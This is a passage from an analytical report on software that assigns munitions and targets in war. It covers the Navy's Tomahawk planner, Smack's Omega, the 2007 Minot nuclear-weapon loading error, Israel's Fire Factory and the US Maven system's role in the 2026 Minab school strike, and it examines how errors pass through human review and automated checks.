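The team tested the program on 22 invented problems and on 13 from two US Third Fleet exercises, Rimpac and Texas-Thunder. Each involved four to eight ships. On a laptop that was ordinary for the time, the weighted method took between 1 and 69 seconds. The ranked method found the same plans but took up to 329 seconds. A simpler method, which finds good plans without guaranteeing the best one, took at most 16 seconds.

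The team also built three much larger problems, each with more than 150 tasks, by planning all the salvos of a strike together. The exact methods would have taken several hours to finish, so the researchers stopped them after ten minutes. The simpler method took 15 to 42 seconds.

An officer had recorded the plans that coordinators made by hand during the two exercises, and the team compared them with the program's. The program filled every requirement in all 13 cases, while the coordinators left some requirements unfilled in 10 of them, including 11 in one case. On average, the coordinators' plans also fell short of the program's exact plans by 31% on spreading the primary missiles, 49% on spreading the backups, 5% on choosing economical missiles and 29% on keeping a valuable second salvo.

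The largest gap between the officers and the program was 460%, on leaving ships with similar numbers of missiles. This percentage overstates how much worse the officers did, because the program's total deviation was below 3 in several cases, and even a modest difference is a huge percentage of such a small number.

The comparison also scores the officers against the researchers' list of goals. Coordinators helped write the list, so the test is reasonably fair, but an officer in a particular exercise may have cared about something the list omits. The unfilled requirements are stronger evidence, because it is hard to imagine a coordinator wanting to leave requirements unfilled.

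Newman and colleagues expected officers to reject a program they couldn't overrule. In their experience, planners distrust "black box" tools and find ways to avoid them. This is why the coordinator can lock any part of the plan and let the program plan the rest around it. Justin Kubu, an officer who studied at the school, added a module that gives likely reasons why the program can't fill a task and suggests changes to the inputs. Changing the earliest or latest launch time usually helped most.

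The Navy later hired a contractor to build the planner into its operational system. It is unclear from the public accounts of the 2026 strikes on Iran whether any version of the planner assigned the missiles.

### How one number can reverse a load-out

The Tomahawk program treats each ship's load-out as fixed. *An Efficient Missile Loadout Planning Tool for Operational Planners*, by a different Newman (Joseph Newman, 2017), addresses the earlier decision of which missiles to load on each ship before it deploys. Another thesis from the school (Templin, 2021) argues that the Navy needs to stop attacks with as few interceptors as possible, to free launch cells for offensive missiles.

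An example with invented figures shows how a program might divide a ship's cells between attack and defence. The ship has 8 cells. With probability 0.8 it will face 6 strike tasks and 2 incoming missiles, and with probability 0.2 it will face 2 strike tasks and 6 incoming missiles. Each completed task adds 1 to the score, and each incoming missile the ship fails to stop subtracts *L*. One interceptor stops one missile.

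If the ship carries 6 strike missiles and 2 interceptors, it scores 6 in the likely case. In the unlikely case, it completes 2 tasks but lets 4 missiles through, so it scores 2 − 4*L*. The expected score is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (2 − 4*L*) = 5.2 − 0.8*L*.

| Strike missiles | Interceptors | Expected score | If *L* = 3 | If *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5.2 − 0.8*L* | **2.8** | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.4 − 0.6*L* | 2.6 | 1.4 |
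| 4 | 4 | 3.6 − 0.4*L* | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 − 0.2*L* | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

Each time the planner swaps a strike missile for an interceptor, the ship completes one fewer task in the likely case and stops one more missile in the unlikely case. The swap is worth making if 0.2*L* is greater than 0.8, which means *L* is greater than 4. The program therefore recommends 6 strike missiles and 2 interceptors when *L* is below 4, and 2 strike missiles and 6 interceptors when it is above 4. An even split, which a cautious person might choose as a hedge, never scores higher than the better of these two loads.

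Setting *L* at 4 makes one unstopped missile count as much as four strike tasks left undone. The penalty in the example is also the same for every missile that gets through, although the first one to hit might put the ship out of action.

An average score can also hide a very bad outcome. With *L* = 3, the winning load scores 6 four times out of five and −10 otherwise. A commander who couldn't accept the −10 might tell the program to maximize the worst-case score instead, and it would then choose 2 strike missiles and 6 interceptors for any positive value of *L*.

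The forecast matters as much as *L*. If *L* stays at 3 but the chance of the heavy attack rises from 20% to just over 25%, the best load becomes 2 and 6. USS Thomas Hudner's change of mission suggests that a planner could easily misjudge that chance by more than five percentage points.

Assuming that one interceptor stops one missile is also a simplification. In *VLS Missile Mix, Firing Policy, and Deterrence Against Red Salvos* (2021), a Naval Postgraduate School project summary, a defending ship may fire several interceptors at once and then check the result. If the ship in the example needs two interceptors for every incoming missile, the best load is 4 and 4, whether *L* is 3 or 5.

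Templin thought that the Navy's current firing policies might be too conservative and use too many interceptors. Under a "shoot-look-shoot" policy, a ship can save interceptors by firing one, checking whether it hit, and firing another only if it missed. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of success, two have an 84% chance of stopping a missile whether the ship fires them together or in turn. Firing in turn uses only 1.4 interceptors on average, but the ship needs enough time for the second shot. A weakness of the policy, according to the project summary, is that it takes no account of how far away the ship detects the attack, how many interceptors it has left or the kind of threat it faces.

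### Who chooses *L*

Fleet command seems best placed to decide how much strike power to give up for protection, since it decides how many Tomahawks each ship carries. But the number could also come from an analyst who enters a trial value while building the program, sees sensible load-outs and leaves it there. A ship's captain would probably want a higher *L* than a regional commander with a long list of targets. If the software showed them only the finished load-out, neither might notice the disagreement.

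One remedy is to show commanders the results without *L*. The load with 6 strike missiles completes 5.2 tasks on average and lets 0.8 missiles through. The even split completes 3.6 and lets 0.4 through, and the load with 6 interceptors completes 2 and stops every missile. A commander can choose between those outcomes without assigning a value to a missile hit. Norkin likewise treats damage to targets and the cost of weapons as separate criteria, with a curve of best compromises between them. Newman and colleagues consider such curves extremely useful for decision-makers but warn that the task becomes harder with more than two goals, and their own program has eight.

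An optimiser makes this kind of checking fairly easy. It should give the same plan from the same data and settings, so a reviewer can change *L* from 3 to 5, run the program again and see which cells change. An officer who plans by hand also has some view of how many strike tasks a missile hit is worth, but may never write it down.

An optimiser does not correct a bad objective. A poor default value could affect every ship in the fleet, whereas one officer's odd judgement affects only the ships that officer plans for. Checking the program's arithmetic will not reveal the problem, because the arithmetic is right. Calling the result "optimal" may also discourage people from questioning the objective.

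### Smack Technologies' Omega

In 2016 Andy Markoff was a US Marine Raider in the campaign to drive the Islamic State out of the Iraqi city of Mosul. He had thousands of potential targets and few weapons, so he had to decide whether each target was worth a weapon or whether to save it for a target that might appear later. He made these decisions in his head, he says in Military Times' *Defense startup’s AI aims to make every munition count* (2026). Markoff is now chief executive of Smack Technologies, whose software Omega is meant to help commanders make them.

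Omega covers a much longer period than a single Tomahawk strike. Markoff says it works out how to sequence strikes over a month or two to wear down an enemy force systematically. In the company's demonstration video, a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects factors such as units and boundaries. The software then produces plans and detailed workflows, and offers the commander options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. During the operation, the commander can revise the plan as weather forecasts, inventories and intelligence reports change.

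Markoff says that people sometimes need about a month to build the long-range plan. According to CNA's *Pentagon pressure to move AI faster drives Smack's new funding round*, Smack says Omega can generate options in minutes and repair a disrupted battle plan in seconds. Markoff also told Military Times that Omega's plans look like what a human would create. His description is weaker evidence than the Tomahawk team's comparison with officers' plans from real exercises, since a plan can look professional and still waste missiles. Military Times doesn't report a comparable test of Omega.

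Smack is still moving from prototypes to production. In July 2026 it announced prototyping contracts with the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. In September it told Military Times that it had contracts with three branches of the US military and expected to have them with all six by the end of the year. According to Markoff, the Marine Corps and the Navy pressed Smack to speed up production after the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

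In its video, Smack compares Omega to Amazon's solution to the "last-mile" problem of getting parcels to customers' doors. Both assign scarce vehicles or weapons to destinations and put them in order. However, a delivery succeeds when the parcel arrives, while a missile can hit its intended target without advancing the campaign's aim. The enemy will also move targets in response.

Omega's objective may also be harder to inspect than the Tomahawk program's. The company says it uses reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by trial and error to earn a high score, called a reward. The reward has the same role as *V*ⱼ and *L*, but it shapes the model during training, so an officer who disagrees with it may not be able to change one number and run the program again. Military Times describes commanders supplying documents and choosing units and boundaries, but doesn't mention them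 setting a value for each target or for the munitions left at the end.

Smack distinguishes its models from commercial language models, which other researchers have proposed for similar work. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) presents a method in which a language model drives the assignment of interceptors to targets as a battle changes. The paper also describes a conventional formulation, which uses a table with a score for each pair of interceptor and target. A reviewer can question individual entries in that table. If a language model chose the pairings directly, the reviewer would have only its answer and any explanation it gave. It might be safer to have the language model suggest the scores and an optimiser make the assignment, so that an officer could check the scores first.

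In Smack Technologies' *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026), Markoff argues for keeping humans in the process "where they are ethically and strategically valuable" and removing them elsewhere. Deciding how many strike tasks are worth one missile hit on a ship seems like a job for humans. Markoff might agree, since he told WIRED's *AI JOE* that the people who make sure the technology is used ethically "need to be in a uniform". Officers could take that responsibility only if Smack showed them what its training rewarded and let them change it.

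## The 2007 Minot loading error

All the programs described so far rely on a record of where each weapon is. In August 2007, the record used at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota was wrong. Airmen loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads under the wing of a B-52 bomber, believing the warheads had already been removed, and the aircraft flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. AI was not involved, but investigators published an unusually detailed account of how the wrong load got past the people responsible for checking it.

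### A change of plan that few people heard about

The Air Force was moving its Advanced Cruise Missiles from Minot to Barksdale before eventually scrapping them. Crews at Minot replaced each nuclear warhead with an inert payload, then sent the missiles south on bombers. Each wing of a B-52 carried a pylon, a rack of six missiles. Flying the missiles would take eight months instead of 24 by road and save $1.6 million.

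An armed missile and an inert one look the same from outside. To tell them apart, somebody has to shine a flashlight into a small window in each missile and read the label inside. The Air Force allowed both kinds in the same shelter.

Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the official investigation, writes in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* that the original plan for 30 August was to fly two pylons, GZ203 and GZ377. In mid-August the maintenance section swapped GZ203 for another pylon, GZ358. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, explains in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) that some parts on GZ358 would expire sooner. Technicians prepared GZ358 and GZ377 for the flight, while GZ203 stayed in its shelter with six live warheads.

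Schedulers entered the change in a detailed list of jobs, but not in the slides that supervisors used at their meetings. A very junior airman produced those slides, which had become the schedule in practice because nobody followed the printed one. The next week's slides listed GZ203 again. On 23 August the supervisors hurried through their last meeting of the week because a power cut was due. One of them copied the two original numbers into his notes and then onto a whiteboard. The bomb wing's formal schedule also listed GZ203.

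### The checks at Minot

On the morning of 29 August a handling team collected GZ377 and then, at 8:49, opened the shelter that held GZ203. The team had to check every missile in the shelter before doing anything else, which the Defense Science Board says should take about 45 minutes. A tractor pulled GZ203 out at 9:12. Over the years, crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer during the check. Raaberg concluded that this time the team did not check the payloads on GZ203 at all.

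The tow drivers also had to verify the payload. The driver who towed GZ377 admitted that he had skipped this check because he was sure the missiles were inert, which they were. GZ377 carried two paper signs marking it for the ferry flight and GZ203 had none, but nobody on the team acted on the difference.

One person, the chief of the maintenance bay, did object. When the deputy head of the handling section phoned him while the tow team was at the shelters, he said that GZ203 was not ready to go. The deputy looked for GZ203 in a schedule on a shared drive and could not find it. He then called the tow team's leader, who told him that he had the wrong schedule and that the number was on the whiteboard. The deputy checked the whiteboard and another schedule, decided that the team leader was right, and never called the bay chief back. People had probably copied both entries from the slides, in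 which case their agreement was no evidence that the slides were right.

Munitions control, the office that gives permission to move weapons, could have looked up pylon GZ203 in its tracking software, MUNSCON, which correctly listed the pylon as carrying warheads. The controller on duty testified that controllers did not usually check the software at that stage, and his supervisor said he had never trained them to.

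Accounts differ on whether the crew chief had to verify the payload when accepting the load at the aircraft. The Defense Science Board lists the crew chief among those required to do so. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Air Force's university, found no such requirement for a flight that everyone expected to be non-nuclear. The separate crew that attached the pylons confirmed that each missile was in its safe setting, but its checklist did not require it to check what was inside.

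The bomber's radar navigator was responsible for the last check and had to inspect all 12 missiles, but looked at only one, on pylon GZ377. Some members of the squadron had come to think that a spot check was enough. Because six of the 12 missiles were nuclear-armed, checking one at random had a 50% chance of revealing the mistake, while checking one on each pylon would have been certain to reveal it.

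### Thirty-five hours

The bomber stood on the flight line overnight. At a February 2008 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell confirmed that the extra guards normally posted around nuclear weapons were absent at Minot and that the pilots did not know what they were carrying. According to Raaberg, the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but could have dropped them in an emergency.

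The B-52 took off at 8:40 on 30 August and landed at 11:23, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007). Barksdale's crews unloaded it between 7:00 and 8:30 that evening. The handling crew that came to move the missiles into storage followed its checklist, looked through the windows and found the warheads.

Based on those times, the warheads had been out of their shelter for about 35 hours without anyone noticing they were missing. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, put the figure at over 36 hours.

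### What the investigators blamed

Raaberg blamed the error on "a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership". He told the Senate that about 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do. Major General Richard Newton, who presented the findings to the press, called the error an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen.

The rest of the evidence does not fit that description well. The Defense Science Board found that Minot had gradually gone from marking inert missiles with placards and orange cones to using only a sheet of paper. Bomber crews no longer signed for weapons by serial number each time custody changed. That requirement had created a hold point at every handover. Some crews did not think that "verify" meant looking at the missile. In June 2007 a two-person handling crew had failed an unannounced test of the same missile check, and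 its sergeant was in the same role on 29 August. Raaberg reported that failure himself, but called it the only sliver of a trend.

A wider review, the U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008), concluded that the service had focused less on its nuclear mission since 1991 and had lost expertise as a result. This decline is a better explanation for why so many people were careless at once than the failings of one small group.

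### What changed

The Air Force counted its entire nuclear stockpile, suspended the ferry flights and withdrew the Minot bomb wing's certification for its wartime missions. Three colonels lost their commands, and 90 people were temporarily barred from nuclear duties. In June 2008 the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff resigned over this and other incidents, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents. That October the Air Force announced a new command to control all its nuclear bombers and missiles.

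The three reviews together made 132 recommendations, and by February 2008 the Air Force had completed nearly a quarter of them. The Defense Science Board wanted to bring back signed handovers by serial number and to store armed and inert missiles separately. Raaberg asked for a single schedule with strict control over changes. He also recommended checking every missile leaving the storage area for radiation and comparing each bill of lading (the list of a shipment's contents) with the actual load.

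Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, describes a follow-up, three and a half years after the flight, that found both improvements and serious remaining problems. The board also recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units. Earlier inspections had not caught the shortcuts that crews were taking.

### Could a machine have caught it?

The case for a machine is that much of the evidence was already available at Minot.

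| Source | What it showed about GZ203 | Who acted on it before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking software | Warheads in every missile | Nobody |
| Detailed job list | GZ358 would replace it | The maintenance bay, which prepared GZ358 |
| Work in the maintenance bay | No preparation for the flight | The bay chief, who objected by phone |
| Flight-line cameras | No ferry signs | Nobody |
| Slides, whiteboard and wing schedule | Due to go to the bomber | The handling team and its supervisors |

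A fairly simple program without AI could have checked the request to move GZ203 against the tracking software and refused permission. Raaberg recommended standard munitions software for the whole Air Force and suggested that automated tracking might help in future.

The comparison works only if the tracking entry is right. It was right in this case, but the program would have missed the error if a technician had removed the warheads from one pylon and updated the entry for another. The comparison also has to run automatically, since the controller had the data and didn't check it.

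Somebody also has to act on the warning. A colleague who knew the work well gave the deputy a correct warning, and he dropped it after a phone call and a check against a whiteboard. He might have dismissed a computer's warning just as quickly, especially if earlier ones had been false alarms. The program would need to block the move until somebody had inspected the missiles, without allowing the tow team to clear the block by pointing to the schedule.

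A camera with image-recognition software could have detected the missing signs on GZ203, but it would have missed the error if someone had taped a sign to the wrong pylon. A radiation detector responds to the warhead itself, so it could reveal the error even if all the paperwork and signs were wrong. It would still need regular testing, and if inert payloads set it off, crews would learn to ignore it.

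### Could a machine have made it worse?

If Minot had used software to issue orders directly from the wing's schedule, the program would have sent the number GZ203 to the tow team, munitions control, the bomber's crew and Barksdale within seconds. Anyone who compared the orders would have found that they matched.

The program might also have removed the only warning people received. The bay chief learned about GZ203 only because the deputy phoned her about the day's moves. If software had sent her the tow team's timetable, the deputy would have had no reason to call.

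A computer at Barksdale checking the delivery against the schedule would have found the expected two pylons and 12 missiles, and their numbers would have matched. If the base had relied on that match without checking the missiles' windows, it could have stored the warheads as inert payloads.

This reading assumes that the software takes the schedule as correct and that nobody looks at the weapons later. A second mistake, which Spencer and colleagues examine alongside Minot, shows how that can happen. In 2005 the Air Force's supply software automatically ordered that ten classified forward sections for Minuteman III nuclear missiles be sent to a base in Wyoming. A manager decided that the base had too many and had four sent to a warehouse in Utah. The base failed to mark the container properly, and the warehouse staff did not open it. When a barcode scan failed, they picked a stock number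 that turned out to be for a helicopter battery.

In 2006 the warehouse sent the missile parts to Taiwan, which had ordered helicopter batteries. Taiwan reported the problem in January 2007, but the US government took another 14 months to acknowledge it. People, not software, chose the false label on the container. With that label in place, the warehouse could send missile parts even when its paperwork matched Taiwan's order.

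### Why more checks may not help

If four checks each miss one error in ten and fail independently, all four will miss only one error in 10,000. The checks at Minot did not fail independently, because most of the people involved believed that the missiles were inert and so had the same reason not to look. Another check that relied on the schedule would have added very little, whether a person or a computer did it. A computer's approval could even make an error more likely to get through, because automation bias may give the next person another reason to skip the inspection.

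The crew at Barksdale didn't particularly suspect the load either, but it found the warheads because it looked at the missiles. An independent inspector can therefore know what the paperwork says, as long as the inspection can prove the paperwork wrong. The inspection has to cover every missile, or at least every separately prepared group, and finish before the trailer moves.

Software can produce a schedule in seconds, but checking a shelter properly still takes about 45 minutes. As the paperwork gets faster, these checks will look more like the cause of the delay, and crews at Minot had already found ways to shorten the checks.

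## Fire Factory and Maven: matching munitions to targets in war

In a large air campaign, planners may have to match weapons to hundreds of targets a day. Israel and the United States have both used AI for this. Little is publicly known about Israel's system, Fire Factory, but much more is known about the US Maven Smart System, including how a school in Iran went through the system and ended up on a target list.

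### Fire Factory

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) were using two AI systems to plan air raids. One recommends targets, and the other, Fire Factory, plans strikes on targets the military has already approved. It calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023).

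A single program therefore handles a raid's load-out, weapon-target assignment and timing. A poor load is a shorter-lived problem on an aircraft than on a destroyer, because ground crews can load different weapons for the next flight.

The Japan Times (2023), which carried more of the Bloomberg text, cites an unnamed IDF official who said that human operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans. The official's account leaves out how many people do this, how long they take and how often they refuse. Raid plans are also harder to vet well than individual targets, because an officer can examine the evidence about one building but can't compare thousands of pairings of targets and aircraft with the alternatives the program rejected.

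Later coverage adds little independent evidence. Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report* repeats the story, except that it says Fire Factory examines data from previous attacks. If so, the program may have learned from past raids and could repeat their mistakes. But Ynetnews was summarising the same report, so the difference may be a summarising error. The IDF would not comment on specific operations, and the public record does not show which raids it planned with Fire Factory.

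### How Maven connects data to real objects

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that grew out of the project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users.

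Before Maven, analysts had to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Maven displays the data on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

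In Palantir's software, the Ontology links datasets and models to the real things they represent, such as facilities and equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

For example, one database might record a destroyer's position, another its fuel and a third its missiles, each using a different reference number for the ship. An ontology would combine these records into one digital object and link it to the objects for the ship's headquarters, the port that holds its spare missiles, and so on. When the ship fired a missile and the crew updated the stock record, every planner viewing the ship's object would see how many missiles were left.

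The same design can spread an error. If an old record lists a building as a naval base, every tool that uses the building's object will start from that label. On the map, the label may look as certain as one an analyst checked the day before.

### What Maven recommends

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. The user selects the target, and Maven proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

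Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a similar account of Maven's use in the Iran war at a Palantir conference in March 2026. He said that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated a course of action for it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that this course of action included the direction of attack and the munitions to use. Maven is therefore a decision-support system for choosing both targets and weapons.

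Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since barred from its work. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that the system drafted a legal justification for each strike. This could save a military lawyer time writing, but it also means the lawyer starts from a finished argument in favour of the strike.

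Time, distance and fuel help a commander to hit a target quickly, but they don't show whether to save the missile for a more important one. Several of the Tomahawk program's eight goals were meant to address that question. Maven may account for munitions stocks in ways that the demonstrations don't show. But in September 2026 Stanley said the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

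Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, without asking whether more strikes will win the war. By July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

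### Transportation Command's wartime apps

Maven also helped move troops and cargo. US Transportation Command used it to build new tools during the war. For the first time, the command put data scientists beside the staff in its operations centre, where they could watch the movements and attacks on the same screens.

The staff brought problems to the scientists, and Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, asked for a basic working version of each tool within 24 hours. The scientists then revised it as users gave feedback. Samuelson told Vincent that they made roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks. DART, the command's planning program from 1991, took eight weeks to prototype, but it was probably much larger than most of these apps.

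One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect the command, such as cables about restrictions on flying over a country. Another collected data on aircraft and cargo over 24 hours. Each morning General Randall Reed, the commander, could ask what had happened and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said a team of four or five people used to spend hours on this.

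These are the command's own figures, from the official whose team built the apps. They measure speed, and Samuelson gave no error rate. A summary that missed ten late flights would look as tidy as a correct one, though the people who used to compile it might have noticed something odd. The command could check by having staff compile the summary by hand on a few random days and comparing it with the app's version. Samuelson said some of the prototypes are still in use, which suggests at least those were helpful.

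### How long people had to review each target

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and had passed 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS estimated that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day (cited in Al-Monitor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. In testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and another data platform with making this possible.

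A rough calculation shows how much human attention each target could have received. If *R* reviewers each work *H* hours a day for *d* days on *N* recommended targets, the average is

minutes per target = 60 × *R* × *H* × *d* / *N*

The number of people who reviewed targets for Central Command is not public, so *R* has to be assumed. CSIS quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. The table uses 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift a day and only reviewing targets, which gives a total of 14,400 minutes a day.

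| Case | Targets | Days of review | Minutes per target | Minutes per person if four people check each target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day's targets, reviewed that day | 1,000 | 1 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| First day's targets, reviewed beforehand | 1,000 | 3 | 43.2 | 10.8 |
| Later pace | 400 | 1 | 36 | 9 |

The second case is probably the most realistic for the first day. More than 1,000 potential targets had to be assessed and approved within days before the attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The three-day figure is an assumption.

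The result depends heavily on *R*. With 200 reviewers, the first case would allow 144 minutes per target instead of 14.4. If reviewers rejected one recommendation for every target they approved, they would have twice as many to read and half as long for each. The average can also overstate the time available for a step that only a few people perform. If two lawyers, one on each shift, had to read all 1,000 files in a day, they would have less than a minute and a half for each.

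CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper more modestly called the campaign nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. US forces could evidently attack on a large scale without Maven. The Army exercises suggest that the bigger change is that the work now requires far fewer people, so fewer people may look at each target.

### The strike on Minab

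On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation republished as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

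#### An outdated record

The school's land had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall appeared between the school and the compound between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website.

The main US intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. At least one American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

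NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the wall and the pitch. The officials may have used an even older picture, or may not have recognised what they saw.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts. According to the officials, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

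The site then passed through human review, which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label remained high throughout. As at Minot, several checks relied on the same wrong belief.

#### Warnings and missing checks

Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

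The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear whether that platform was Maven. If the sources are right, the software identified the problem but let the target proceed without the new check. A hold point would have stopped the target until somebody had looked at a recent image.

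Another possible check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon had cut its teams for this work by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the target.

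#### The unpublished investigation

By March a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public (2026). In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported that the Pentagon planned to delay its release until after the elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

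The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days don't start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

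#### What part AI played

In early accounts, former military officials told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people had fed Maven outdated data, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Officials later told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of the causes. These accounts are compatible, because people failed to correct the record and some of them then trusted the software to catch what they had missed.

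None of the accounts shows that an AI model misidentified the school as a base. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. That is worrying for other targets but doesn't explain this error, because the wrong label was already in the database. It is also unknown whether Claude ranked the school or drafted a legal case for attacking it, whether Maven recommended the Tomahawks, or how long anyone spent on the file.

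Staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake, but Semafor points out that automation increases the number of possible strikes and therefore of possible errors. Suppose one target record in 1,000 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, and nobody catches the errors. A force that struck 1,000 targets would hit one such building, while a force that struck 13,000 would hit 13.

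After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and look for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. To catch an error like the one at Minab, the software would need evidence from outside the main database, such as the analyst's 2019 note. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps, according to NDTV. Staff could come to rely too much on that check, too.

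### Human decision or formality

US officials maintain that people made the decisions. Cooper said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", but that humans still decided what to attack and when. A Pentagon official later told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, although targeting doctrine revised in April anticipates systems in which AI acts while people monitor it.

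Critics question the value of those decisions. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House fears that automation bias could reduce the approval of targets to "a mere formality". Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, and that mistakes are bound to follow.

The officials are describing who has the authority to order a strike, while the critics are asking what that person does before ordering it. Both could be right about Minab, where people reviewed and approved the target, but apparently nobody with the power to remove it compared the old label with current evidence. Even the 3.6 minutes in the table's most hurried case might be enough to find a school's website, but a reviewer who was already sure the site was a base would have had little reason to search.

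Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. He adds that militaries don't get tools that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

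The Pentagon could answer part of the criticism by publishing how often reviewers reject Maven's recommendations and how long they spend on each. Those figures would still be ambiguous, since a high approval rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that reviewers weren't looking closely. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor.

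A better test would be to plant a few civilian sites with outdated military labels in an exercise and count how many the reviewers approve. A handling crew at Minot failed a similar unannounced test.

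## Agent Network: AI agents that coordinate military plans

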